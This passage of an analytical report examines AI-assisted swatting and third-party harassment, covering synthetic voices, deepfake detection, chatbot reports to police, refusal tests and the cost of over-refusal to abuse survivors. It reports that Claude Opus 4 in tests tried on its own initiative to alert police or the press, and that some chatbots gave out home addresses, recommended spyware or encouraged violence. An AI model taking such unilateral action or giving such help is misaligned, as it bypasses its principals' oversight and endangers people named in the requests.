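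*United States v. Filion* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) says that in February 2025 the judge ordered three years of supervised release after Filion's four-year prison term. Prosecutors said there were too many calls to charge them all, and the Dubuque calls were not among the four they charged. The department's announcements of the plea and the sentence don't mention a synthetic voice. The conviction therefore establishes that Filion ran a large swatting campaign, but not how he made the voice. The method made little legal difference, since a threat spoken by a computer is still a threat.

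### Reading lines and answering questions

A swatter who uses a synthetic voice still has to take part in the call, because dispatchers ask questions. They asked Torswats where he was, what had happened and what his name was, and the voice answered in close to real time. When the operator in Dubuque exclaimed "You did what?!", the voice repeated its sentence about the explosives. Most likely, a person was listening and typing or choosing each line, although Vice could not establish this.

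A conversational voice system would listen to the dispatcher and compose the answers itself. There appears to be no documented swatting by such a system. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reported that in March 2026 somebody used an AI-generated voice to demand $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threaten a bombing, but the Alliance didn't say in its brief account whether a person was choosing the words.

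The technology for such a call exists. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes tests in which voice systems played a 911 dispatcher calling back after a call was cut off. A system that can play the dispatcher could presumably play the caller, if its developer's safeguards allowed it. This is an inference from the tests, which are not evidence that anyone has made such a call.

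Automation would also save a swatter less work than it would save an impersonator who has to answer hundreds of strangers. Filion made 375 calls over about 17 months, or roughly 22 a month, which a teenager could manage by hand. The larger effect might be that people who would panic or laugh on the phone (Torswats once forgot to cut his own laugh from a recording) become willing to swat if software speaks for them.

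### Frightened relatives

A caller can also sincerely report an emergency that someone faked with AI. In October 2025, a mother in Fountain, Colorado, received a text from her daughter saying that a strange man had walked into the house and asked to use the bathroom. The text included a photograph of him. The mother could not reach her daughter again, so she called 911.

Every available officer went to the house, according to KRDO's *Police warn against viral AI intruder prank* (2025). Nobody answered the door at first, which made the situation look worse. The officers were preparing to force their way in when the daughter appeared and explained that it was a prank. She had followed a social media trend in which people used AI to add a "homeless man" to a picture of their home, sent it to a relative and recorded the reaction.

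Police elsewhere received similar calls. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, had investigated three by mid-October, and those in Yonkers, New York, said the prank had happened "a few times", according to *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (Najib, 2025). Police1's *'AI homeless man prank'* reports two calls in Round Rock, Texas, and one in Poole, England. Irish police also responded to hoaxes, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025).

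These incidents are the best-documented way AI has brought police to a home where nothing was wrong. They are not quite swatting, because the pranksters apparently wanted to scare a parent, not summon the police. But the mother in Fountain and the officers were still unwitting instruments, and someone who did want armed police at the door could deceive a relative in the same way.

Fountain police said nobody would face charges because the mother had believed her daughter was in danger. To be charged, they said, the daughter would have had to call 911 herself, knowing that the image was fake. That explains their decision in this case, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a prankster who intended a relative to call the police could be responsible for the false report. Salem police, by contrast, warned pranksters that they could be charged over false emergency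 calls.

The department in Fountain also advised people to check with their family before reporting such a picture. This is sensible if the family member can be reached, but the mother in that case had tried to contact her daughter and called the police partly because she got no reply.

### The FBI's warning signs

In an August 2026 notice, the FBI lists signs that a report may be a swatting attempt. The notice is for the public, including schools and businesses that may receive such a call, and the FBI advises people to consider the signs together. Some signs depend on the caller lying poorly or not knowing the area. A synthetic voice could remove some of those weaknesses, but it would not remove signs that come from the phone connection or the absence of other witnesses.

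| Sign | Does it depend on a human caller's weaknesses? | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The call comes through an internet phone service, often with an odd or blocked number | No | Many honest callers use internet phones |
| The caller rings a non-emergency number | No | People in distress may ring whichever police number they know |
| Nobody else reports the emergency | No | A crime inside a house may have only one witness |
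| The call comes from abroad | No | A relative overseas may be reporting something real, and many swatters are American |
| Details are vague, or answers change | Mostly | Shock makes honest callers vague and inconsistent |
| The caller mispronounces local names | Partly | Visitors and recent arrivals mispronounce them too |
| The caller is oddly calm or seems to be reading | Mostly | Some people go calm in a crisis |

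A person who has to invent a crime while someone questions him tends to give vague and changing answers. A conversational AI system might be more consistent, though language models also make up details and can contradict themselves. A speech program may mispronounce a local street name, just as a caller from another state would.

Synthetic speech has so far had its clearest effect on how calm callers sound, which has made hoaxes easier to notice. Emergency staff who believed they had heard an AI voice described a robotic tone, a flat cadence or unusual phrasing. As voices improve, this clue will probably become less useful, and dispatchers who have learned to listen for a robotic voice may trust a natural-sounding one too much.

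The absence of other callers is a more robust sign of a hoax because it depends on the event rather than the caller. If a gunman were firing in a crowded school, dozens of people would call. The sign is much weaker for private houses, which are still the most common target.

None of these signs would have helped much in Fountain. The mother's fear was real, and she knew her daughter's name and where the house was. She was the only caller, but a dispatcher would expect that if a stranger had walked into a house where her daughter was alone. The useful clue was that she had not seen the man herself. She told the dispatcher about the text and the photograph, so the officers could have known that her report relied entirely on a picture from someone who had stopped answering.

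### What call centres report

The survey of emergency call centres by APCO and the Public Safety Threat Alliance recorded 262 instances in which staff said they had heard AI-generated voices. Staff judged this by ear, so the true number could be lower or higher. They might have mistaken a person reading from a script over a bad line for an AI, or failed to notice a convincing synthetic voice.

Respondents had more trouble with older methods. Of the 766 respondents, 549 named false caller ID as a barrier to checking a call, and 466 named internet phone services. The alliance also considers recorded background noise, such as gunfire or screaming, far more dangerous than a suspicious voice. These recordings don't require AI, and they work by making the dispatcher feel there is no time to doubt the call.

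Many centres lack training and written procedures for handling swatting calls. Staff trained on swatting reported more confidence in questioning callers and spotting inconsistencies, but the survey didn't measure whether they were better at it. Without a written procedure, the response can depend on who is working that shift.

Centres also have trouble learning from each other. In the survey, 277 respondents said no central body tracked their swatting data, and 445 wanted a national database. Such a database could help in cases like one from February 2026, when a caller told a law enforcement agency that he had just shot his wife, and deputies found nothing wrong at the address. The resident worked for an online gaming company and had been swatted before, and the same phone number had been used for a similar call to a department in another state.

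A dispatcher who knew all this at the start would have had good reason to be suspicious, whatever the caller sounded like. But a person whom swatters have targeted repeatedly can still have a real emergency, so a warning on their address must not delay help.

### Can people or software recognise a synthetic voice?

Ordinary listeners are not good at telling whether a voice is AI-generated. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were right about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used clips of scam calls, listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time.

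The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), analysed 1,768 people who played an online game of spotting fakes. Median accuracy was about 67 per cent, and 72 per cent among those who rated themselves experts in IT. More worryingly for emergency calls, players did worse on real voices than on most kinds of fake, apparently because they had become too suspicious. Dispatchers have much more experience of frightened callers than the players, so the percentages may not carry over to them, but a dispatcher who was similarly suspicious could doubt a real caller whose life was in danger.

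Software does better in good conditions. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to misclassify the same share of fake voices as real ones. At an equal error rate of 6 per cent, the detector misses 6 in every 100 fake voices and wrongly flags 6 in every 100 real ones. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing at random.

Telephone lines make fake voices harder to detect because they remove much of the sound. The narrowest standard keeps only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz. That range is enough to understand speech, but it leaves out high frequencies that can help expose a fake. Phone networks then compress the remaining sound with software called a codec.

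*SONAR* (2025) gives the clearest measure of the first effect. As the sampling rate of the test recordings fell from 16 to 4 kilohertz, which removes the higher frequencies, the detector's equal error rate rose from about 6 per cent towards 50. Traditional phone audio is sampled at 8 kilohertz, between those two rates. The problem is serious for a detector straight out of the laboratory, but retraining the detector on similarly narrow audio restored most of its accuracy.

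Compression adds a second source of error. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compared detectors across seven line and codec conditions. With a full set of acoustic features, the equal error rate varied by 13 percentage points across conditions and was unstable on narrow telephone audio. With four features, it varied by only 3.4 points, but the smaller set was not more accurate overall. The researchers present it as a way to explain a result, not as a detector to use alone.

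*Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (2025) found a similar weakness in detectors trained on clean recordings, using tests that simulated six codecs and several levels of data loss. Detectors could also mistake genuine callers for fakes, since *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector may learn to treat signs of compression as evidence of fakery and flag real speech from a voice-messaging app.

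Fear in a caller's voice may also make detection harder. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) tested seven detectors on speech whose emotion changes partway through, as a caller's might. Some combinations of detector and recordings had equal error rates above 50 per cent, meaning that the detector tended to rate real voices as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. Those rates cover speech with steady emotion as well as speech with changing emotion, so emotion alone does not explain them.

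None of these figures comes from emergency calls. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) gets closer to real conditions by sending fake speech through actual phone calls, but it focuses on telephone banking, where a bank can hold a suspicious transfer while it checks. An independent benchmark run by the company Podonos now includes two telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, but no results for them had appeared when *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's detector, was published.

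Even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms when synthetic-voice hoaxes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are hoaxes using a synthetic voice, and that the detector misses 10 per cent of the hoaxes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real callers. It would catch nine hoaxes and flag 999 real callers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

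Dispatchers need to know whether an emergency is real, and an artificial voice is only one piece of evidence about that. Even a perfect detector of artificial voices would miss some hoaxes and flag some real emergencies. Barriss used his own voice for the hoax call that led to the death in Wichita, and a person who cannot speak may use a speech device to report a real fire.

Some products analyze the whole call instead. *AikiTech*, a notice for one of them, describes software that uses a live transcript and data about the call to weigh signs of a real emergency against signs of a hoax. This design is more sensible, but a vendor's description is not evidence that it works.

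### Why police still have to go

Suppose that a centre receives 100 reports of a shooting or hostage-taking in a private house, all with several warning signs, and that 90 are hoaxes and 10 are real. These figures are illustrative.

If the police ignore all 100 calls, three of the ten real emergencies end in a death that officers would have prevented. If officers go and treat every report as fact, they prevent those three deaths, but one hoax in 300 ends with a death at the door. If the dispatcher tells them that the report may be false, they approach more carefully and that risk falls to one in 3,000, but the delay causes a death in one real emergency out of 100.

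| Response to 100 doubtful calls | Expected deaths in real emergencies | Expected deaths in hoaxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Send officers who take the report as fact | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Send officers who know it may be a hoax | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

On these numbers, ignoring the calls is by far the worst choice, even though nine out of ten are false. Ignoring a call would be better than sending officers who take the report as fact only if the centre were about 99 per cent sure that the call was a hoax, and no set of warning signs is likely to make it that sure.

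Which response is better depends mainly on how much harm the delay does. With these figures, the careful approach is better unless the delay causes a death in more than 2.7 per cent of real emergencies. A few minutes spent phoning the house may do little harm when the report is that a man has already shot someone and is now barricaded inside, but the same delay could lead to several deaths if a gunman is moving through a school. However, school staff can say at once whether they hear shooting, which is why the Public Safety Threat Alliance advises centres to arrange trusted contacts there in advance.

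In May 2026, police in Virginia received a call reporting gunshots and arguing at the home of Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. The dispatcher could not reach the caller on the number provided and told the officers, "Unknown if it's going to be a swatting situation or not." They responded anyway and contacted the Supreme Court police at the house, who helped them establish that the report was false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justice Barrett's Home Targeted in Swatting Call, Police Say* (2026).

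Barrett has guards around the clock, but most people have nobody outside who can tell the police that nothing is wrong. Officers can still phone the house, speak to a neighbour or watch from a distance before they confront anyone. It is most important that dispatchers tell officers about any doubts, because their suspicion won't protect the person who opens the door if the officers have heard only that there is a killer in the house.

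### When an AI company calls the police

AI companies now also send reports to the police. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors conversations for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The messages were so severe that they went to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The sheriff said she later told his office that she used AI like a "diary".

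Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The company had not commented publicly on the case by early October, so this account of its monitoring comes from the investigators.

The same kind of report can protect a target. In August 2026 OpenAI's systems detected a Florida man's plans to murder his former girlfriend, and the company told the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). An AI system wrote that summary, so some details may be wrong, but if it is broadly right, OpenAI's report may have saved the woman's life.

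Failing to report a user can also be dangerous. OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account but did not report it to the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to Mother Jones (2026). Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report might not have prevented the attack. Still, the case gives companies a strong reason to report more, whether or not the law requires them to warn anyone.

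More reports will mean more mistakes, because people vent, write crime fiction and tell chatbots they will do things they would never do. If the woman in Florida really thought of Claude as a diary, she may have been recording her anger rather than announcing a plan, although any reviewer would find the remark about a gun hard to ignore. A reviewer who misreads a conversation could send armed officers to an innocent person even when no harasser is involved.

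### Could someone plant a threat?

Human reviewers are good at judging what a message means but much worse at telling who wrote it. Suppose Daniel uses Maria's chatbot account to write a threat to shoot up an office. The company's filter would flag the words whoever had typed them. A human reviewer might recognise a joke or a short story, but if Daniel had written a plain threat, the reviewer would see it under Maria's name.

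Former partners are particularly likely to know each other's passwords or to have shared a device, so this is a realistic worry for people who are being stalked. The sheriff in Florida warned users that they are "never truly anonymous". A company may well be able to trace a message to an account, but it takes more work to show that the account's owner wrote it.

Reviewers and detectives usually have more time to check whether an account's owner wrote a threat than a dispatcher has to assess a call. In the Florida case, up to four days passed between the first message and the charge, while police answering a swatting call may have minutes. Reviewers or detectives could compare the login with the owner's usual devices and locations, or ask whether the threat fits the rest of the account. They could also find out whether the owner has reported a stalker or obtained a protection order. They would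 have less time for these checks if the threat seemed urgent, and a harasser has every reason to make it sound urgent.

According to Constantin, an intelligence detective took over the Florida case only after deputies had detained the woman. That order makes sense if the police fear an imminent shooting, but someone framed by a harasser would face armed officers before she had a chance to explain. The companies can reduce this danger by stating in their reports to the police what the companies don't know. A note such as "this account, author unconfirmed" would serve the same purpose as the dispatcher's warning about the call to Barrett's home.

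If an AI agent contacted the authorities itself, no person would review the report before it was sent. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's safety testing, describes similar behaviour. The model sometimes tried to alert law enforcement or the press in test scenarios involving serious wrongdoing, when researchers gave it suitable tools and told it to take initiative. The setting was artificial, and most people's chatbots have neither those tools nor those instructions.

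These tests are also relevant to planted evidence, because the researchers made up the incriminating material and the model tried to report it. An agent that reads someone's email could be misled in the same way, since a forged document can contain the same text as a real one. The simplest safeguard is for the agent to raise its concern with a person who can make enquiries and decide whether to call the police.

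The cases in Florida and British Columbia don't show whether a harasser has ever misdirected a report in this way, because in all of them the authorities attribute the threats or plans to the account's own user. A successful deception might also be hard to recognise afterwards. The company would learn of its mistake only if somebody told it, and the person arrested would have to persuade the police that she didn't write the words in her account.

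## Can a chatbot recognise this use, and when should it refuse?

A chatbot can recognise harassment through third parties only if the text it receives contains signs of it. That text is usually the company's instructions, any persona description and the conversation so far, sometimes with saved details or web search results. The model cannot check that a user who calls herself Maria is Maria, or that the sister she mentions has agreed to anything.

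People reveal a good deal about their intentions in what they write. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) studied posts from a Reddit forum about stalking. Most came from victims, but some seemed to come from people who wanted help abusing someone. Two researchers who separately labelled a sample agreed almost perfectly about which posts were which. A language model then labelled 100 further posts and scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

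This is encouraging, but the labels were based on what the posts said, and nobody checked who had written them. A stalker who convincingly posed as a victim would have been labelled as one, and the false accusations in the British helpline study showed that some stalkers do this.

### Three kinds of request

Some requests are openly hostile, as when Daniel asks for an advertisement that will bring strangers to Maria's door and frighten her. Others have both legitimate and abusive uses. A request for Maria's home address could come from an old friend, a lawyer's clerk with papers to deliver or a stalker. Still others look harmless on their own, such as a request for a friendly notice about a free table.

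A chatbot should refuse the hostile request, and the decision is easy because Daniel has stated his purpose. In the requests for the address and the notice, the model can't distinguish Daniel from honest users who send the same words, so the company has to consider what each of them would lose if the model refused.

| Request | What an honest user loses if the chatbot refuses | What a harasser loses |
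|---|---|---|
| A notice about a free table | A few minutes of writing | A few minutes of writing |
| A private person's home address | A quick answer | A quick answer |
| Advice on finding a tracking app on one's own phone | Possibly her safety | Very little |
| A public chatbot that gives out a real person's address | Almost nothing | Many hours of automated conversation |

Refusing to write the notice would not stop Daniel, who can write thirty words himself. Refusing to create the public chatbot would deny him the one thing automation offers him, a way to answer all the strangers. The address is harder to decide, because a refusal would inconvenience both users equally, but Maria would bear the consequences of a wrong guess.

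### A character with a real woman's name and address

A user might give a persona service a full street address and ask for a character called Maria who will chat with the public. This describes James Florence's chatbots, but it could also describe a novelist's.

If Maria is invented, the novelist needs a name and perhaps a town. A street address adds little to the character, and if the street exists, somebody probably lives at that number and hasn't agreed to be contacted by the character's fans.

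Maria might also be the user, perhaps because she teaches piano at home and wants a chatbot to deal with enquiries. Her consent makes the persona legitimate, provided people know they are talking to software. She would still be safer if the chatbot collected enquiries and she herself sent her address to the pupils she accepted.

If Maria is someone else, it matters who can talk to the chatbot. A woman who has to confront her former partner might want to rehearse with a private chatbot that plays him. It would need his name and his manner of arguing but not his address. A public chatbot that speaks as him without his consent is impersonation, even if it never gives his address.

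| Who the character is | Create the character? | Include the street address? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person | Yes | No, or an obviously fictional one |
| The user | Yes, if it discloses that it is a chatbot | No |
| Someone else, for private rehearsal | Usually | No |
| Someone else, open to the public | Not without that person's consent | No |

The chatbot may not be able to tell which of these cases it is dealing with, which makes it hard to decide whether to create the character. But it should always leave out the address, the most dangerous detail, whatever the user's motive.

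### A rule about content

The example suggests a rule about content: a chatbot should never write text that combines a real person's identity, a place where strangers can find that person, and an invitation to come. The rule has to cover more than homes, since some of Matthew Herrick's visitors went to the restaurant where he worked.

The rule fits the impersonation cases well. Sayer's advertisements and chats contained all three elements, as did the messages that Herrick attributed to his former boyfriend. Florence had set up his chatbots to provide all three as well. Any two of the elements are much less dangerous without the third. Telephone directories used to list names and addresses together, and an invitation that doesn't name a place doesn't tell people where to go.

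Other forms of harassment fall outside it because they don't involve an invitation. Examples are Barriss's hoax call in Wichita, which did require an address, and the reports about Doe that reached her family and employer.

The word "never" also causes problems for honest users. A notice for Maria's own garage sale contains all three elements, as does a death notice that invites mourners back to the family's house. A chatbot that refused to write these would annoy thousands of people and only slightly inconvenience Daniel. It could leave a blank for the address, but Daniel could fill it in as easily as an honest user.

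The rule is much more useful where the software itself delivers the invitation. A chatbot that drafts a garage-sale notice is finished once the user has the text, while a public persona or an AI agent keeps dealing with strangers after the user has left. A company could reasonably apply the rule strictly to personas and agents. In ordinary drafting, it could treat the combination only as a reason to look for other signs of abuse, such as sexual claims about the person named. An agent that posts garage-sale notices would need an exception, for which the service could ask for proof that the address belongs to the user.

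Even under the strict version, the software has to judge whether a person is real, which is also a difficulty with JanitorAI's ban on characters modelled on private people. The service could avoid this judgement by treating every full residential address as real. That would restrict fiction very little, although the rule would need an exception for addresses such as Sherlock Holmes's 221B Baker Street.

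The three elements may also appear at different times, so a filter that checks each message separately can miss the combination. The service has to apply the rule to the persona's description and the whole conversation together, and some patterns show up only across several conversations.

A chatbot may also need to refuse partway through a conversation that began harmlessly. If it is posing as Maria and Paul tells it from her house that something is wrong, it should stop inviting people, regardless of its instructions.

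### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, covers most of this conduct. Among other things, it forbids users to:

- coordinate the harassment or intimidation of a person or group
- impersonate real people in order to mislead others about who is speaking
- violate privacy law, for example by sharing personal information without consent
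- compile personal information about people, or unmask anonymous ones, in order to harass them
- have a model rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent

Anthropic's ban on ratings seems to cover the scores in the reports about Doe, although her former boyfriend used ChatGPT, which Anthropic's policy doesn't govern. The ban appears in a section on surveillance and law enforcement, so Anthropic may have been thinking of governments rather than former partners. The policy also prohibits erotic chats, which would rule out a chatbot like Florence's even if it didn't give out the victim's address. It permits clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Its general rules don't name swatting, but the bans on intimidation and on disrupting emergency services would presumably apply.

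The impersonation rule predates Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which explains that the company gathered its existing rules on fake accounts and similar deception into one section after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of such accounts. The same wording applies to a man impersonating one woman, but his use is much smaller in scale and harder to notice.

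Several of these rules depend on purpose or consent, the facts a model is most likely to lack. Compiling someone's details breaks the harassment rule if the user does it "in order to harass", and Daniel will not mention that purpose. The policy gives Anthropic grounds to suspend his account once it learns what he is doing, but it doesn't help Claude recognise during the conversation that the person asking about Maria is Daniel.

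OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. One is harm minimisation, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which means attending to the circumstances of those affected. That should include Maria, who is not in the conversation and can't object. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what a user intends.

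OpenAI's Model Spec guides its models, while the company's Usage Policies bind users. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may prohibit the use of its services for threats, intimidation and harassment, and may revoke access when it detects someone planning violence.

General principles are useful here only if they help with doubtful cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The request for a table notice is difficult because its consequences are "foreseeable" only to someone who knows about Daniel.

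McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women, objected to a line in an earlier Model Spec that told the model not to engage in gratuitous abuse or harassment of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". They worried that users could invoke the exception through role play or creative writing. The exception has innocent uses, such as when a user asks for a comic roast of himself, but a user who asks for abuse of someone else cannot consent on that person's behalf.

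More broadly, the report criticises the policies of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. They ban stalking and harassment and make users responsible for the output, but don't explain how the model identifies or blocks requests that could lead to such abuse. The ban does little to protect a target if the chatbot still gives her address to the user.

### Home addresses on request

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes a test of Grok that Futurism reported in December 2025. Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, and Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four others. A stranger could therefore have found at least 14 of the 33. Grok cited a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, as the source of some of the home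 addresses. xAI may have changed Grok since then.

Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. But he didn't name anyone, so there was nobody to look up. Futurism's test was much harder to pass, so his result doesn't show how the other chatbots would have done on it.

He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Both described several kinds of source, and Gemini named specific people-search sites, which sell or publish personal details. ChatGPT named ten such sites after a follow-up question. Both warned him against using an address to stalk or harass anyone.

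Sherman finds these answers troubling because they make it easier to locate a person, though he acknowledges that a search engine would lead to the same sites. Another reason to be cautious about banning them is that someone who wants her address taken down needs much the same list of sites to find out who is publishing it. Data brokers and people-search sites are one of the 11 categories of technology in the victims' questions that Tabassum and colleagues collected.

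The case for refusing to look up a named private person is stronger than the case for refusing to list sites, because a user who is given an address has nothing left to search for. The old friend with a birthday card can message Maria and ask where she lives, and a clerk with legal papers has other ways to find her. A chatbot also doesn't need to look anybody up to explain how to have a listing removed.

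### Tests in which the user's intentions were visible

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published the best-known recent refusal test in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios were based on real attacks in the United States and Europe and included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

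Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives some of the individual rates behind the overall result, in which eight of the ten helped more often than not:

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100 per cent of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97 per cent |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in more than half, and discouraged the user in 76 per cent |

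Refusal and discouragement are separate measures, because a chatbot can decline to help with an attack without arguing against it. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

The test measured help with violence, not harassment through third parties. The researchers also put clues into their prompts, such as racist or antisemitic language, so that a chatbot could infer what the user wanted. A chatbot that helps despite such clues would probably also write a notice about a table. But good results on this test are weak evidence that a chatbot would protect Maria, because one that refuses to help with a bombing may still write the notice, which contains no such clues.

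Futurism's *Action Plan* describes a smaller test, on stalking, in which Grok set out tactics that an obsessive former partner might use and recommended spyware apps. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts and encouraged the user to seek mental health care. The journalists did not compare the chatbots systematically, but their result agrees with the address test, which also showed Grok to be unusually compliant at the time.

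### The study behind the October 2026 reports

In October 2026 the technology news site Digital Trends published *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026), and warned in the full headline that such prompts could help stalkers spy on victims. The site tagged the article with ChatGPT, Claude and two lesser-known chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, that support survivors of partner abuse. The article is almost certainly based on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), which includes the same four chatbots.

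The study was mainly about survivors. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where some of the researchers work, titled its press release on the findings *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*. The researchers collected questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora and chose 193 for the evaluation. They set aside 54 as potentially adversarial, meaning they suggested an intention to abuse someone. One was a request for spyware that would work on a particular phone.

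All four chatbots could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of the adversarial questions. It isn't clear how many questions that figure covers. The researchers put all 193 questions to every chatbot, but for Ruth and Aimee they graded only 49 answers by hand, six of them to adversarial questions. If the two thirds refers to those six, each chatbot answered four.

"Manipulative prompts" is also an odd description of the adversarial questions, most of which were ordinary forum posts that nobody had designed to trick a chatbot. However, the researchers told GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model in the study, in its prompt that every asker was a victim of partner abuse, even when the question suggested the opposite. The result therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o would have handled the same questions without that introduction.

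The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and a version of Claude from February 2025, both of which were old by the time of the October news coverage. Newer models may do better or worse, and the coverage is not evidence either way.

### What refusing costs people who need help

None of the four chatbots refused a survivor's question, but Prakash and colleagues found 86 per cent of the 268 answers they graded inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for Aimee.

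Many of the unsafe answers would have been good advice after an ordinary hack. Changing a password, for example, keeps out a thief, but a controlling partner who finds himself locked out may delete evidence or become violent. The chatbots often failed to warn about this. When 114 survivors rated a selection of answers, fear of retaliation came up 72 times in their comments. They rated the answers that experts considered faultless no higher than the rest, which suggests that survivors may find it hard to tell good advice from bad, although there were only 22 faultless answers to compare.

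If a company makes its chatbot refuse such questions, users have to look elsewhere. To measure what they would find, Tabassum and colleagues put the same kinds of question to a search engine, a Reddit forum and five chatbots, then had people examine a sample of the responses.

| Source of advice | Share of sampled responses with damaging guidance |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 19.6 per cent |
| Web pages | 17.3 per cent |
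| Reddit threads | 13.3 per cent |

Reddit did best on this measure, but its threads were less consistently relevant, and more than a fifth of the questions drew at least one toxic comment. Nearly two thirds of the questions led to at least one web page with a link that several security scanners had flagged. Chatbots gave slightly more damaging advice, but a victim they refused to help would not have a safe alternative in Reddit or the web. Expert help is also scarce. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology abuse.

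Refusals would also mostly affect victims, at least judging by this forum. Tabassum and colleagues extracted 2,797 questions from victims and 242 associated with abusive intent, so a chatbot that refused them all would turn away more than 11 victims' questions for every abusive one. The ratio may differ among chatbot users, because a forum about stalking attracts victims and stalkers may prefer to ask in private. It also doesn't settle whether a chatbot should refuse, since one answer to a stalker could do more harm than a dozen refusals.

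A chatbot should decide whether to answer by weighing how much the answer would help a victim against how much it would help a harasser. Instructions for finding a tracking app on one's own phone are valuable to a victim and nearly useless to the person who installed it, while the reverse is true of instructions for putting the app on someone else's phone. A chatbot asked for both can give the first and refuse the second.

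Harmful requests are not always easy to recognise. Prakash and colleagues point out that stalking software and parental-control apps can do much the same things and differ mainly in purpose and consent. Chatbots often recommended parental-control apps as though being on sale in an app store made them legitimate. A parent and a controlling husband may ask for the same product in the same words, and then the chatbot can't tell them apart from the request alone.

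### The missing benchmark

There appears to be no public benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) for harassment through third parties. Research on the wider subject is also thin. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women. Half of these concerned a single chatbot, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

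Researchers have tested related problems since then. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online. Elevate tested 11 chatbots on the risk that they would help radicalise a user who came to them with a grievance. Lyu and colleagues tested whether chatbots would write an abuser's messages to his victim. Neither test involves someone like Paul, whom the user deceives into doing the harm.

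A benchmark for this kind of harassment would have to include requests that no model can judge correctly. If Maria and Daniel ask for the same notice in the same words, researchers can't sensibly score a chatbot on telling them apart. They could instead measure how soon the chatbot stops after Paul reports that something is wrong, and whether a public persona withholds a real address no matter who supplied it. They would also need to include requests for help from targets, because otherwise a chatbot could earn a perfect score by refusing everyone.

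## What can AI companies detect that a single conversation does not show?

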